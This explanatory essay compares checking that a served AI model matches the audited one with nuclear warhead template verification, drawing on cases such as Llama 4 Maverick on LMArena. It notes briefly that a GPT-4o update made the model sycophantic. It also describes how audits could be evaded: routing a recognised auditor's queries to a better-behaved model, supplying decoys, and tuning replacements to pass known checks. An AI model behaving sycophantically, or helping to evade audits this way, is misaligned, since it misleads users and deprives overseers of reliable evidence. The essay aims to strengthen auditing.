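# Confirming that a deployed AI model is the one that was audited: a comparison with nuclear warhead inspection

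## The problem, and why warhead inspection is a useful comparison

An audit of an AI model is a set of tests of how the model behaves, for example whether it helps with dangerous requests or treats similar job applicants alike. Developers, outside evaluators and public bodies publish the results, and regulators and customers rely on them. But the tests were run on one model at one time. Someone who reads the results and then uses the service, perhaps months later, sends questions to a remote computer, and nothing on the screen shows whether the same model is answering.

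*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) splits any safety claim about an online AI service into two assertions. The first is that evaluators tested a system and found that it had the claimed property. The second is that people who use the service under the same name reach that system. Better tests strengthen only the first. A claim can be true of the tested system and still be of little use to a customer, because nobody can tell whether that system is the one now running.

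### One name, changing parts

Suppose a company sells a chat assistant called Larch. It runs on a model whose architecture and weights determine what it computes. The weights are numbers learned in training and stored in a file. In January the company freezes one version of the model, names it larch-2026-01-15, and lets an auditor test it. A fixed version like this is called a snapshot. Larch is only the product name, and the company can use any snapshot under that name.

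In March the company finds Larch too expensive to run, so it quantizes the model, converting the weights from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. This saves memory and money but slightly changes the outputs. In April it adds two lines to the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every user's question, and loosens a filter that used to block medical queries. In June it starts sending short questions to a smaller, cheaper model. In September it trains a new version and moves the name Larch to it, so users see the same name throughout all these changes.

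The September change replaced the weights. The others changed the deployment configuration, which is everything besides the weights that shapes an answer: system prompt, filters, routing, numerical precision, sampling settings (how random the choice of each word is) and tools such as web search. Some changes are hard to classify. Quantization involves no new training, but it changes the numbers in the weights file, and *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) groups it with changes to the model. Routing is also hard to classify, because a user whose question goes to the small model gets an answer from weights that the auditor never saw.

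The audited model is the January snapshot together with its January configuration. The served model is whatever model and configuration produce the answers users receive. The provider is the company that runs the served model. It does not have to be the company that trained the model, because anyone with enough hardware can download openly published weights and rent out access to them.

Real services change similarly. In April 2025 an OpenAI training update made GPT-4o unusually eager to agree with its users, and the company withdrew the update within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the model was labelled GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

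*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) describes a slower case. In September 2025, Facchini had four models decide how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university, and a year later tried to repeat the audit. The providers had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available through the access route Facchini had used. The fourth, a dated snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name. Facchini made the same 5,400 calls with byte-identical prompts. The nine measured bias effects, tested jointly, differed between the two dates (p = 0.005), and the premium for founders from elite universities had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. No single effect remained significant after the strictest statistical correction, so the evidence that something changed is stronger than the evidence for any particular change. A repeat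 five weeks later found no detectable difference from the second audit, which makes random variation a less likely explanation.

Facchini could not tell from the answers whether GPT-4.1's provider had changed how it served the same model (Facchini's "version drift") or had replaced or removed the model behind the name ("product drift"). Google, by contrast, documented that it sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash from October 8, 2026.

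For a survey, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same GPT-4.1 snapshot 11,600 identical requests between March and May 2026. With each answer, OpenAI returned a short code that, according to its documentation, identifies the server configuration behind the answer. The researchers collected 163 different codes, and the most common accounted for only 8.4% of the answers. This is not evidence of 163 different models, because OpenAI has not published exactly what the code means, and new hardware or serving software could account for much of the variety. But a dated name, the most precise label a customer can ask for, leaves a good deal about how the answers are produced unspecified.

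Some of this variation is harmless, which makes checking harder. *CertClaim* (2026), a proposal for checking services that sell AI coding agents, notes that a provider controls the weights, sampling settings, reasoning mode, system prompts and numerical format, and may be allowed to change several of them. It argues that existing tests either flag honest providers for permitted changes or miss altered versions of the model that the provider claims to serve. Someone therefore has to decide how much a model can vary and still count as the same model. None of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall surveyed published enough for an outsider to confirm that the served model is the evaluated one.

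### What a warhead inspector needs to know

Arms controllers have worked on a similar problem for decades. Nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia limited deployed strategic weapons, and inspectors counted warheads indirectly, through the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, explain that this method would not work for a treaty that also limited warheads in storage, because inspectors would have to examine individual weapons. No such treaty exists, but weapons laboratories have been designing equipment for one since the 1980s.

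In a warhead inspection, the host is the state that owns the weapons. It presents a closed container and declares that there is a warhead inside, perhaps one it has promised to dismantle. The inspector, who works for the other side, has to confirm this, since the host could hand in a dummy and keep the weapon. But the inspector may not open the container or see a detailed measurement of its contents, because the warhead's design is secret. *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015) reduces the problem to whether the host can convince someone that an object is a nuclear weapon without revealing anything else.

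The usual answer is an information barrier, a device that takes the sensitive measurement, keeps it inside, and displays only a pass or a fail. Philippe and colleagues report that people who work on these projects usually expect the host to supply the device. This protects the host's secrets, but the inspector then has to rely on the inspected party's machine. An auditor who wants to check a commercial AI service is in a similar position, because the provider owns the servers.

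In the attribute approach, the device tests the item for properties that the two sides have agreed on, such as the presence of more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. In the template approach, it compares the item with a reference item that both sides already accept as genuine, without testing for any particular property.

Template comparisons are harder to cheat than attribute tests. *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control* (Kane, Lemley and colleagues, 2000) says that warhead designs differ so much that agreed ranges wide enough to cover them all might also admit lumps of nuclear material that are not weapons. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) also warns of hoax objects that pass every attribute test. In a template comparison, the exact values stay behind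 the information barrier, so the two sides never have to negotiate them and the tolerances can be tight. Likewise, an evaluator who reruns a safety benchmark on a live AI service is doing an attribute test, and a different model could get the same score.

The standard example of template matching is the Trusted Radiation Identification System, or TRIS, from Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory. Seager, Mitchell and colleagues describe how it works in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*. A detector records the gamma rays coming from the reference item. A processor subtracts the background radiation and sorts what remains into a few broad energy bands. It then creates the template by signing the result with a digital key. It derives the key from random numbers supplied by both host and inspector, so neither can forge a template alone.

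To check a test item, the object the host now presents, TRIS takes the same measurement and computes a score. It squares the difference from the template in each band, divides by the scatter expected in that band, and averages the results over the bands. A score below 4 passes. The expected scatter includes an allowance for ordinary variation between weapons of the same type, whose isotopes are never quite identical. Sandia's engineers dealt with the tolerance problem here by setting an explicit number.

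*Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) notes that a TRIS template needs only 16 numbers (Sandia's own early description has 17 energy bands) and proposes storing the numbers on a punched card. Staff at Pantex, a US nuclear weapons plant, have used the same method since 1994, in an earlier Sandia system, to confirm which plutonium component is in which container. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) presents a redesign with modern electronics.

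Some authors use "template" to mean the genuine warhead itself, but it is clearer to call the warhead the reference item and the record made from it the template.

### Initialization, substitution and completeness

A perfect comparison can still mislead, and the warhead literature is useful mainly because it has separated the ways in which this happens.

Initialization means establishing that the reference item is what its owner says it is before comparing other items with it. Yan and Glaser call this the most fundamental challenge of the template approach. If a host passed off a dummy as the trusted warhead, TRIS would record the dummy as the reference, and every later dummy of the same build would pass. They suggest that the inspector pick the reference item at random from deployed weapons. The reason, according to Kane and colleagues, is that at least some of the devices at a deployment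 site are presumably working weapons.

Larch could fail in the same way. Suppose the auditor tests it over the internet, and the company afterwards sends a weight hash, a short fingerprint of a weight file that changes if any bit of the file changes, and says it belongs to the model just tested. If the hash was computed from a different file, that file will pass every future check even though no auditor has tested it.

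Substitution means replacing the approved object with a different one. A host might let a genuine warhead pass inspection, then swap it for a dummy on the way to the dismantling hall. Inspectors guard against this with a chain of custody, an unbroken record that links the object examined earlier to the one present later. The template and the equipment need the same protection. *Physical Encryption of Sensitive Gamma-Ray Templates* (Hamel, 2019) sets out an imagined procedure for a variant of TRIS, with 12 steps to record a template and 22 to check two items. More than a third of the steps concern seals and custody.

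In the Larch story, the quantized weights, the small model for short questions and the September version are all substitutions, though nobody meant to deceive anyone. Ristea and Mavroudis treat routine change of this kind as the normal case and deliberate concealment as a separate threat. In both cases, a customer who relies on the January audit is relying on a description of something else. But motive matters a great deal to whoever designs the check, because a provider that wants to hide a change and knows which questions the checker will ask can tune the replacement to answer them as the old model did.

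Completeness concerns whether the declaration covers every item that exists. A state could declare 1,000 warheads, have all 1,000 pass inspection, and keep another 50 in an undeclared bunker. Improving TRIS would not help, because inspectors would never point the detector at those 50. Inspectors have encountered this failure with nuclear facilities rather than finished warheads. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts how Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while under international inspection. Part of the secret programme ran in buildings next to the declared sites that inspectors were visiting, and it was discovered only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

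An AI developer could hide models without needing a bunker. Larch's maker could truthfully list its public chat service as running the audited snapshot but omit other models that it runs for business customers or its own staff.

### How the two cases line up

| Role | Warhead inspection | AI audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Party that controls the item and guards its details | Host | Provider |
| Party that checks it with limited access | Inspector | Auditor |
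| Object already accepted as genuine | Reference item | Audited model |
| Record kept for later comparisons | Template, such as a gamma-ray spectrum | Stored fingerprint, such as a weight hash or a set of reference outputs |
| Object now under examination | Test item | Served model |
| Owner's account of everything it has | Stockpile declaration | List of deployments |

The mapping is a tool for analysis, and the resemblance proves nothing by itself. One gap is that the table has no row for the user. A warhead inspector reports to the government that relies on the result, whereas an AI auditor publishes the finding and leaves, and the people who depend on it mostly cannot check anything.

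Baker drew broader lessons for AI from the same history. He reviewed non-proliferation agreements, US-Russian arms limits and nuclear test bans, and asked whether states could verify a treaty on AI, chiefly one restricting the use of large numbers of specialized chips to train models. He was cautiously optimistic, concluding that with substantial preparation, most of the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than ones nuclear inspectors have managed. Matching a served model to an audited one is a narrower task than verifying such a treaty, but one of the differences Baker lists between AI and nuclear arms control applies directly to it. Verifying an AI treaty may require catching violations from limited access to source code, hardware or models, which has no obvious precedent in nuclear arms control.

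This warning applies most to the rows for the template and the test item, where a computation on data replaces a physical measurement of an object. A row is worth keeping if it helps predict where a real AI check will fail, which can be tested on actual cases.

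## A warhead template with a public hash: the Princeton protocol of 2020

The first case is a warhead inspection protocol that already uses a cryptographic hash. Glaser and colleagues proposed keeping a warhead template on a punched card to fix a weakness in TRIS. TRIS keeps its signed template in electronic form, so the inspector learns nothing about the numbers inside and has to trust the electronics that hold them. By 2020 nobody had authenticated an information barrier, which means showing to the inspector's satisfaction that the device takes a real measurement and displays the true result. In the group's design, the card holds the template and the machine has it in memory only while switched on, which keeps the secret out of permanent electronic storage.

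### Making the card

Working alone, the host first records the gamma rays from a warhead of the type in question, using the same kind of detector that later inspections will use. It then sorts the gamma rays by energy into 12 bins, each 250 kiloelectronvolts wide, and the 12 totals form the template. In the prototype, every measurement stops at 262,144 counts (2 to the power 18). That takes a little over two minutes at about 2,000 counts a second, the rate for the plutonium in the group's tests.

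The host punches the twelve totals onto a card with room for 512 bits. Each total takes 24 bits, for 288 in all. A checksum for catching reading errors takes another 16. The host fills the remaining 208 bits with padding of its choice.

During an inspection, the machine reads the card, computes its hash with a standard function called SHA3-512, and displays the result. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the card, but anyone can guess the card's contents, hash the guess and see whether the two hashes match. A foreign weapons designer might guess the 12 totals rather well. Random padding protects the secret because even a designer who had all 12 exactly right would have to try up to 2^208 paddings, about 4 × 10^62, to confirm the guess. Filling the space with zeros would remove this protection.

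### Accepting the card, then using it

The rest happens with the inspector present:

1. The machine reads the card and displays its hash, which the inspector writes down. The hash is a commitment, a published value that fixes the host to hidden data without revealing the data.
2. The inspector picks a reference item, perhaps straight from the front section of a ballistic missile.
3. The machine measures the reference item and compares it with the card. If the item passes, both sides accept the card and its hash for future use.
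4. At each later inspection the host brings the card back. The inspector checks that the machine displays the same hash as before, and the machine then measures the test item and shows a pass or a fail.

TRIS makes its template from the reference item, but in the Princeton protocol the host writes the template first, and the reference item is used to test it. If the host had punched the card to describe a dummy, a genuine warhead from the missile would fail in step 3.

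The comparison is a chi-squared test:

χ² = Σ (Nᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ, summed over the 12 bins

Tᵢ is the count on the card for bin i, and Nᵢ is the new count. Radioactive decay is random, so a bin that averages 10,000 counts typically varies by about 100, the square root of 10,000. A reading of 10,100 in that bin adds 1 to the score, and a reading of 10,600 adds 36. Because the total is always 262,144, the counts in 11 of the bins determine the twelfth, so the test has 11 degrees of freedom and a matching item scores about 11 on average.

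Glaser and colleagues use a threshold of 30 for illustration. They estimate that a valid item has about a 0.1% chance of scoring higher. The exact figure is nearer 0.16%, so one or two of every 1,000 genuine warheads would fail by chance.

The formula treats the card as noise-free, which is reasonable because the host can measure its own warhead for as long as it likes. It also ignores differences between warheads of the same type, which the TRIS score accounts for. The paper acknowledges that manufacturing tolerances, material and age would spread the scores out, and it leaves the threshold to negotiation. A higher threshold would reject fewer genuine warheads but make it easier to pass off a fake.

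The group tested the protocol on a 4.5 kg solid ball of plutonium at the Device Assembly Facility, a US government site in Nevada. They measured the ball 100 times against a template made from the same ball, and every score fell well below 30. This result is encouraging only about false alarms, because the trial included no dummy and no second warhead. Even that evidence is limited, since 100 passes in a row are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

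Retesting can deal with chance failures. Kütt, Philippe and colleagues (2014), in *Authenticating Nuclear Warheads With High Confidence*, worked out how often to repeat a test that passes 95% of valid items and 5% of invalid ones. Their scheme clears an item at its third pass and rejects it at its fourth failure. This keeps the chance of rejecting a valid item below 0.1% and the chance of clearing an invalid one below 1%, with an average of 3.2 tests per valid item. If an invalid item passes half the time, the average rises to 17.9. The calculation covers only random errors, so a dummy whose spectrum lies within the tolerance will keep passing however often the inspector repeats the test.

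### What the hash checks and what the measurement checks

The hash comparison is exact. If the host changes one hole in the card, the displayed hash changes completely, and there is no tolerance to argue about. But it concerns only the card. The measurement concerns the object, and it can establish only that the object fits the card to within the agreed threshold. Four ways of cheating show how the two checks divide the work:

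| What the host does | Hash | Measurement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Punches a new card to fit a dummy | Differs | Passes |
| Keeps the card and presents a crude dummy | Matches | Fails |
| Keeps the card and presents a dummy that falls within the tolerance | Matches | Passes |
| Gets a dummy accepted as the reference item, then presents copies of it | Matches | Passes |

The inspector catches the first two and misses the others. The third is a weakness of the measurement, and more energy bins or a second kind of radiation test could reduce it. Glaser and colleagues themselves describe the gamma-ray test as a first layer, with more demanding measurements to follow on randomly selected items. The fourth is a failure of initialization, and no improvement to the hash or the detector would help. (A hash of AI weights has the same limited scope as the hash of the card, since it identifies a file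 and leaves open whether that file produces the answers.)

The choice of hash function matters because the host writes the card. If the host could find two different cards with the same hash, it could have the genuine one accepted and later use the other for its dummies. SHA3-512 is among the strongest functions available against this attack.

Both checks also rely on the machine, since a rigged device could display the expected hash and a pass for any card and object. The punched card reduces this problem because a simple electromechanical reader is easier to examine than an encrypted memory, and the prototype runs on a 6502, a processor from the 1970s. The inspector still has to authenticate the hardware and the software that computes the score. In Sandia's redesigned TRIS, Hamel and colleagues confine all sensitive data to one side of the machine, and the other side lets only harmless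 messages through.

The host can also lay a mask with cut-outs over the card and show the inspector a few chosen bits, which isn't possible with a template signed as a single electronic block. One mask might show that the top 11 of a bin's 24 bits are all zero, which means the bin holds fewer than 8,192 counts. Another uncovers the whole of bin 11, where most of the counts come from a weak thorium source used to calibrate the machine. Both sides know roughly how much the thorium should contribute, so the inspector can judge whether the count is plausible. This addresses the worry that the host might hide a radiation source near the equipment to upset the calibration. The host can agree to a more revealing mask years later without changing the card or its hash.

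### Letting the inspector choose last

In 2014 Glaser, Barak and Robert Goldston, a Princeton physicist, published a more radical design in which no device ever records the secret. It is a zero-knowledge protocol, a procedure that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing anything else. The order in which the two sides act is the relevant part here.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston describe the steps in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*. A neutron beam passes through an item and strikes detectors in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. Before the inspection, the host secretly preloads each detector with enough bubbles that a genuine warhead should bring the count to a total both sides have agreed on. If every detector ends at that total, apart from random noise, the inspector has learned nothing about the design.

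A dishonest host could preload a set of detectors to suit a dummy. To prevent this, the protocol requires the host to prepare two sets before the inspector chooses which to use with the reference item and which with the test item. An honest host's sets are interchangeable. If the host made one set for the genuine warhead and another for the dummy, there is a 50% chance that the inspector will pair them the wrong way round, giving counts that miss the agreed total.

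If the two sides repeat the procedure n times, a cheating host escapes detection every time with probability (1/2)ⁿ. This probability is 12.5% after three rounds, 3.1% after five, 0.8% after seven and just under 0.1% after ten. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) gives 95% confidence after the fifth round, rounded down from 96.9%. This calculation holds only if the rounds are independent, so the host has to prepare new detectors and the inspector has to make a new random choice each time. An inspector who always gave the left-hand set to the reference item would learn nothing more by repeating the test.

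Real measurements also miss some mismatches. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, built a small version with aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads and calculated the effect of these misses. If a mismatched item still passes with probability β, and there are n items including the reference, a cheating host escapes detection in one round with probability at most 1/n + β(1 − 1/n). For one reference item, one test item and β = 0.1, that comes to 55%. The inspector then needs eight rounds to push the chance of escape below 1%, compared with seven if the detectors were perfect.

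The 50% depends on how many alternatives the inspector has, so a different design changes it. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, the same three researchers, Glaser, Barak and Goldston, had earlier sketched a version with marbles. The host offers ten pairs of buckets and promises that both buckets in each pair hold the same number of marbles. The inspector opens nine pairs and uses the tenth for the comparison, so a host that rigged one pair escapes detection one time in ten. Testing items in batches also makes cheating easier to detect. Philippe and colleagues calculate that a host trying to slip one fake into 25 items, compared together with a reference item, would have a 96% chance of being caught in a single pass.

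The punched-card protocol can use the same order. If the inspector names the missile only after the machine has displayed the hash, the host must choose a card before knowing which warhead will be inspected.

### The objection from Sandia

Inspector choice can show that two objects are alike. In September 2014 a panel at Sandia, with specialists in radiation detection, cryptography and arms control, reviewed the 2014 protocol and objected that it shows only this. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, points out that all the items a host has ever declared could be identical and still be empty containers. To conclude that they are warheads, the inspector must know on other grounds that one of the compared objects is a warhead.

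The 2014 protocol keeps no record of the reference item, so the inspector has to compare each test item with the reference item itself and be confident each time that nobody has exchanged it. In a dismantling programme that lasted for years, the two sides would have to jointly guard a warhead, or its plutonium core, for all that time, and the panel could see no way to avoid this.

The objection is fair, although the protocol already included random selection at a deployment site and a strong chain of custody. The panel complained that the protocol took the hardest part for granted and left others to supply it. It did admire the inspector's last-minute choice, which it thought could give an inspector confidence even when the host keeps control of the equipment.

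The panel also doubted that measurements could be repeated as easily as rounds of a cryptographic protocol. A computer can run thousands of rounds, but one radiation measurement might take from tens of minutes to hours, and the panel thought that many more than tens of measurements per object would probably be impractical. When the counts miss the agreed total, they reveal part of the secret preload, so even an honest host with a badly aligned warhead could leak design information. This makes it awkward to test the equipment on an object that should fail. Yet Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) note in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* that without such a test, the host could preload every detector to the full total and leave every container empty.

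The same report raises the question of whether a protocol could compare a test item today with the reference item as it was when the parties accepted it. Template systems do this by keeping a record, but they require letting a machine handle the secret. With the punched card, the two sides need the reference item only once, ideally before the first inspection. After that, the card has to stay unchanged instead of the reference item, and the inspector can check it against 128 characters in a notebook. This makes custody much easier, but it doesn't solve the problem of the empty containers.

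### Taking the reference item from a missile

Nearly every proposal therefore takes the reference item from weapons that the host relies on for its defence. Engel and Danagoulian (2019) outline the procedure in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*. Inspectors arrive unannounced at a base for intercontinental missiles and, together with the hosts, pick a weapon at random. Both sides accompany the weapon, under tamper-proof seals, to another site, where the hosts dismantle it in a controlled space that nothing can enter or leave. The plutonium core becomes the reference item. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests that the space could be a curtained-off area in the middle of a hall, so that inspectors can watch the edges without seeing the weapon.

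Inspectors have reason to believe the weapon is real because it was found on a deployed missile. A state that puts a dummy on a missile gives up a working weapon, and it cannot know which missile the inspectors will choose. These incentives might not deter a determined host, however. The Sandia panel considered a host that had earlier installed a fake in a deployed missile to deceive inspectors. It suggested drawing several warheads from a large missile field and showing that they all match. If a tenth of the missiles carried dummies, three random picks would all be dummies only about once in 1,000 times, and a mix of real warheads and dummies would fail the comparison. The panel left the quantitative work to future research.

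Princeton University's account of the project describes a way to avoid relying on a single trusted warhead. Inspectors would measure a large set of items, including some they had chosen from deployed missiles. If all the items match and at least one is real, all are real. Random selection makes it likely that the set includes a real one, but does not guarantee it.

The remedy does not work for a retired type of warhead that no missile carries any more, because each template fits only one type and there is no deployed example to make it from. A warhead also needs seals and escorts on its way from the missile to the first measurement, even if the punched card makes them unnecessary afterwards. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* acknowledges that a full answer would require classified knowledge of how a country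 tracks its own stockpile, and leaves the question open.

The political obstacle is more immediate. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, as Lewis and Stein (2026) discuss in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. In late September the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should already have begun and that it expected them to take a long time, according to DeCamp (2026) in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. For now, no treaty lets inspectors from either country visit the other's missile base and choose a warhead.

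## When the tested model was not the released one: Llama 4 Maverick in 2025

An AI company can end up with the wrong reference model just through loose labelling, whereas a host that passes off a dummy as its reference warhead has to deceive an inspector. The April 2025 case of Llama 4 Maverick can be described without deciding whether anyone meant to mislead.

LMArena is a website that ranks chatbots by popular vote. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. When Meta released its Llama 4 models that month, LMArena's leaderboard entry for one of them, Maverick, was a version named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. It ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many users assumed this was the model Meta had released, but those who tried the released model soon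 noticed that it didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on LMArena.

LMArena responded in a public statement, which the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) reposted on April 8. LMArena said that the entry was a model customized "to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. It published the results of more than 2,000 of the head-to-head votes and promised to add the version that Meta had put on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It also said it was updating its leaderboard policies but did not yet specify the new rules.

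Meta told the news site TechCrunch that the entry was a chat-optimized version it had experimented with, and that this version also performed well on LMArena. AiNews, which quotes this reply, reports that the unmodified Maverick did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The German technology site Heise titled its article *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, but the article acknowledges that LMArena did not expressly forbid customized versions and that Meta had correctly labelled this one as experimental. Heise complained that nobody had told readers that the results did not apply to the freely available model.

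*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study critical of LMArena, reported as many as 27 Meta models in private testing in a single month before the Llama 4 release. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules for such testing had been in place since March 2024, and that a future version of them would explicitly allow every company to test several variants before release.

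Testing many variants also tends to inflate the highest score. If 27 equally good models receive scores with the same standard error, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high. LMArena argued that this bias disappears quickly because users keep voting. New votes do correct a score that is too high by chance, but they don't help when the score is accurate and belongs to a variant that the company never releases.

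### Why this was a failure of initialization

The tested and released versions of Maverick differed from the start, so this was not substitution, in which Meta would have replaced the public model after LMArena tested it. People accepted the experimental variant as the reference item for the name "Llama 4 Maverick", and no later safeguard against swapping could have corrected that.

The error came to light quickly, though. Copies of a fake reference warhead would pass inspection because they would match the fake, but the released Maverick differed from its reference, and the first comparison showed the mismatch. Users could see it by reading the two versions' responses, because the experimental version had a distinctive style and Meta had published the released version for anyone to download. A subtler difference in a model available only through a paid service might have gone unnoticed for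 much longer.

### The case that AI models are easier

As the Sandia panel objected, comparison cannot establish that a reference warhead is a weapon. That depends on the object's history, specifically who built it and for what purpose.

An AI auditor usually wants to know how a model behaves, and can test the reference item for that directly. For claims about behavior, it doesn't matter where the reference item came from. Suppose Larch's maker gives the auditor a specially trained decoy that refuses 98% of dangerous requests. If the company then serves the decoy to all its customers in the same configuration, the audit's result is correct for the model they use. The decoy misleads people only if the company serves something else, and a good comparison between the audited and served models would detect that.

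One part of initialization remains, since the template still has to come from the model the auditor tested. An auditor who runs the tests on a machine they control can compute the weight hash there. An auditor with only remote access can't do this, but can save some of the model's answers during the tests and use them as the template. LMArena collected answers from the experimental Maverick along with the votes, and those answers could have served as a crude template.

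The auditor also has to say which model the record describes. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published its evaluation of GPT-5, a reader asked which version it had tested. Sato, who co-wrote the evaluation, replied that it was gpt-5-thinking and agreed that it would have been good to specify this. OpenAI's document had been clearer. The mistake was small and easy to fix, but someone who read only METR's report could not have known which model to compare with the deployed one.

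### Claims for which the argument fails

The argument applies only to claims about the model that users get. Safety reports also contain claims about all of a company's models or about how it trained them, and for those claims the origin of the tested model does matter.

One such claim is that the auditor tested a developer's most capable model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models at the time. Testing only the models on sale would not have been enough, because METR wanted to assess the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. But testing a model cannot show that its developer has nothing stronger. The auditor has to know what other models exist, and a company that wanted to appear safer than it was would have a reason to offer a weaker one.

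Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* recounts results that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 for an unreleased model it called Model 2. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. An auditor who had received Mythos 5 as the company's strongest model could have tested it perfectly and still missed a model that scored more than 12 points higher.

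Claims about training have the same weakness. Apollo Research, a company that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, plans to examine whether OpenAI's training gave models an incentive to undermine oversight. This requires checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. Testing a checkpoint shows how it behaves, but the result is relevant only if the checkpoint came from the training run in question. Warhead inspectors face a similar problem. An auditor can reduce the uncertainty about a checkpoint's origin by examining training records or watching the checkpoints being saved.

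#### Scores taken from several snapshots

A company may also report results that did not come from the released snapshot. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the document containing the model's test results, that it evaluated the final released snapshot. But Abraham and Bucknall point out that some dangerous-capability figures are instead the highest results across several internal snapshots, including variants with safeguards removed.

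Suppose three snapshots score 30, 45 and 40 on a hacking test and 60, 50 and 55 on a biology test, and the company releases the third. It reports the highest score on each test, 45 and 60, although no snapshot achieved both. These figures are useful as upper limits, since the released model scored only 40 and 55. A cautious developer might prefer them to the exact scores, because one round of testing can miss what a model can do. They are reliable upper limits only if the company tested the released snapshot or one at least as capable.

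The same figures are nearly useless as a template, because an auditor who later tests the served model and gets 40 and 55 cannot tell whether it is the released snapshot or a weaker replacement. For a desirable property, such as the share of dangerous requests a model refuses, reporting the highest result from several snapshots would also make the released one look safer than it is.

#### Tests with safeguards removed

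The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards off for its December 2026 report *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. This makes sense, because refusals would hide the models' abilities and an attacker might get round the safeguards. But the tested configuration is deliberately different from the one ordinary customers use.

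How much this matters for a later comparison depends on how the developer removes the safeguards. If the developer switches off a filter outside the model, the weights stay the same, so the auditor can match the weight hash and list the filter as a known difference in the deployment configuration. If the developer supplies a variant trained to refuse less, the weights and their hash differ. The auditor then has to rely on the developer's account of how the variant relates to the served model, which again depends on how the models were made. An auditor could partly check this account by running both versions on harmless questions, where they should behave much alike, but similar answers would not prove that the two have the same dangerous abilities.

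### Getting the model from the developer

Most outside testing before release uses a model that the developer supplies. OpenAI, for example, told the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in a survey of companies that it had given outside testers early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025).

Testing a model before release lets testers find problems before they reach the public. Testers can also see things that customers usually cannot, such as the raw reasoning a model writes before it answers. But at that stage there is no deployed model to compare with. The company may release the launch candidate unchanged a week later, or it may make one more change first.

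Testers have known for years that the model they test may differ from the one released. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested an early version of GPT-4. *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* quotes the center's conclusion that it would still need to experiment on the final deployed version, and do its own fine-tuning (further training), before anyone could reliably judge what the launched model could do.

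Maverick is another example of a gap between the tested model and the released one, this time on a public leaderboard rather than in a private test. Meta supplied the model for the leaderboard. Readers could guess from its "Experimental" label that the released model might differ, but not how.

### Taking the model from production

An auditor can avoid depending on the developer's choice of model by testing what customers receive. This is easiest with openly published weights, because the auditor can download the file, compute its hash and test that exact file. LMArena did something similar when it added the Hugging Face version of Maverick. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose Chinese developers publish weights, as having had no company involvement. It lists those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships.

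With a closed model, the auditor has to buy access like any other customer. This resembles taking a warhead from a missile for inspection. But a state has to arm its missiles before it knows which one the inspectors will choose, while an AI provider sees which account sent a question before answering it. If the provider recognizes the auditor's account, it can send those questions to a better-behaved model without changing the service for everyone else. An auditor can make this harder by using several ordinary accounts and mixing test questions with normal ones.

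Buying access also comes too late to inform the decision to release the model. The auditor can't switch off the filters or compute a hash of the weights, and the tests may never reach the small model that answers short questions.

The two methods work better together. An auditor could test the launch candidate in the developer's secure environment, save its answers to some undisclosed questions, and put the same questions to the public service after launch. A mismatch would show that the audit needed to be reviewed, though it would not reveal what had changed.

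### Working inside the company

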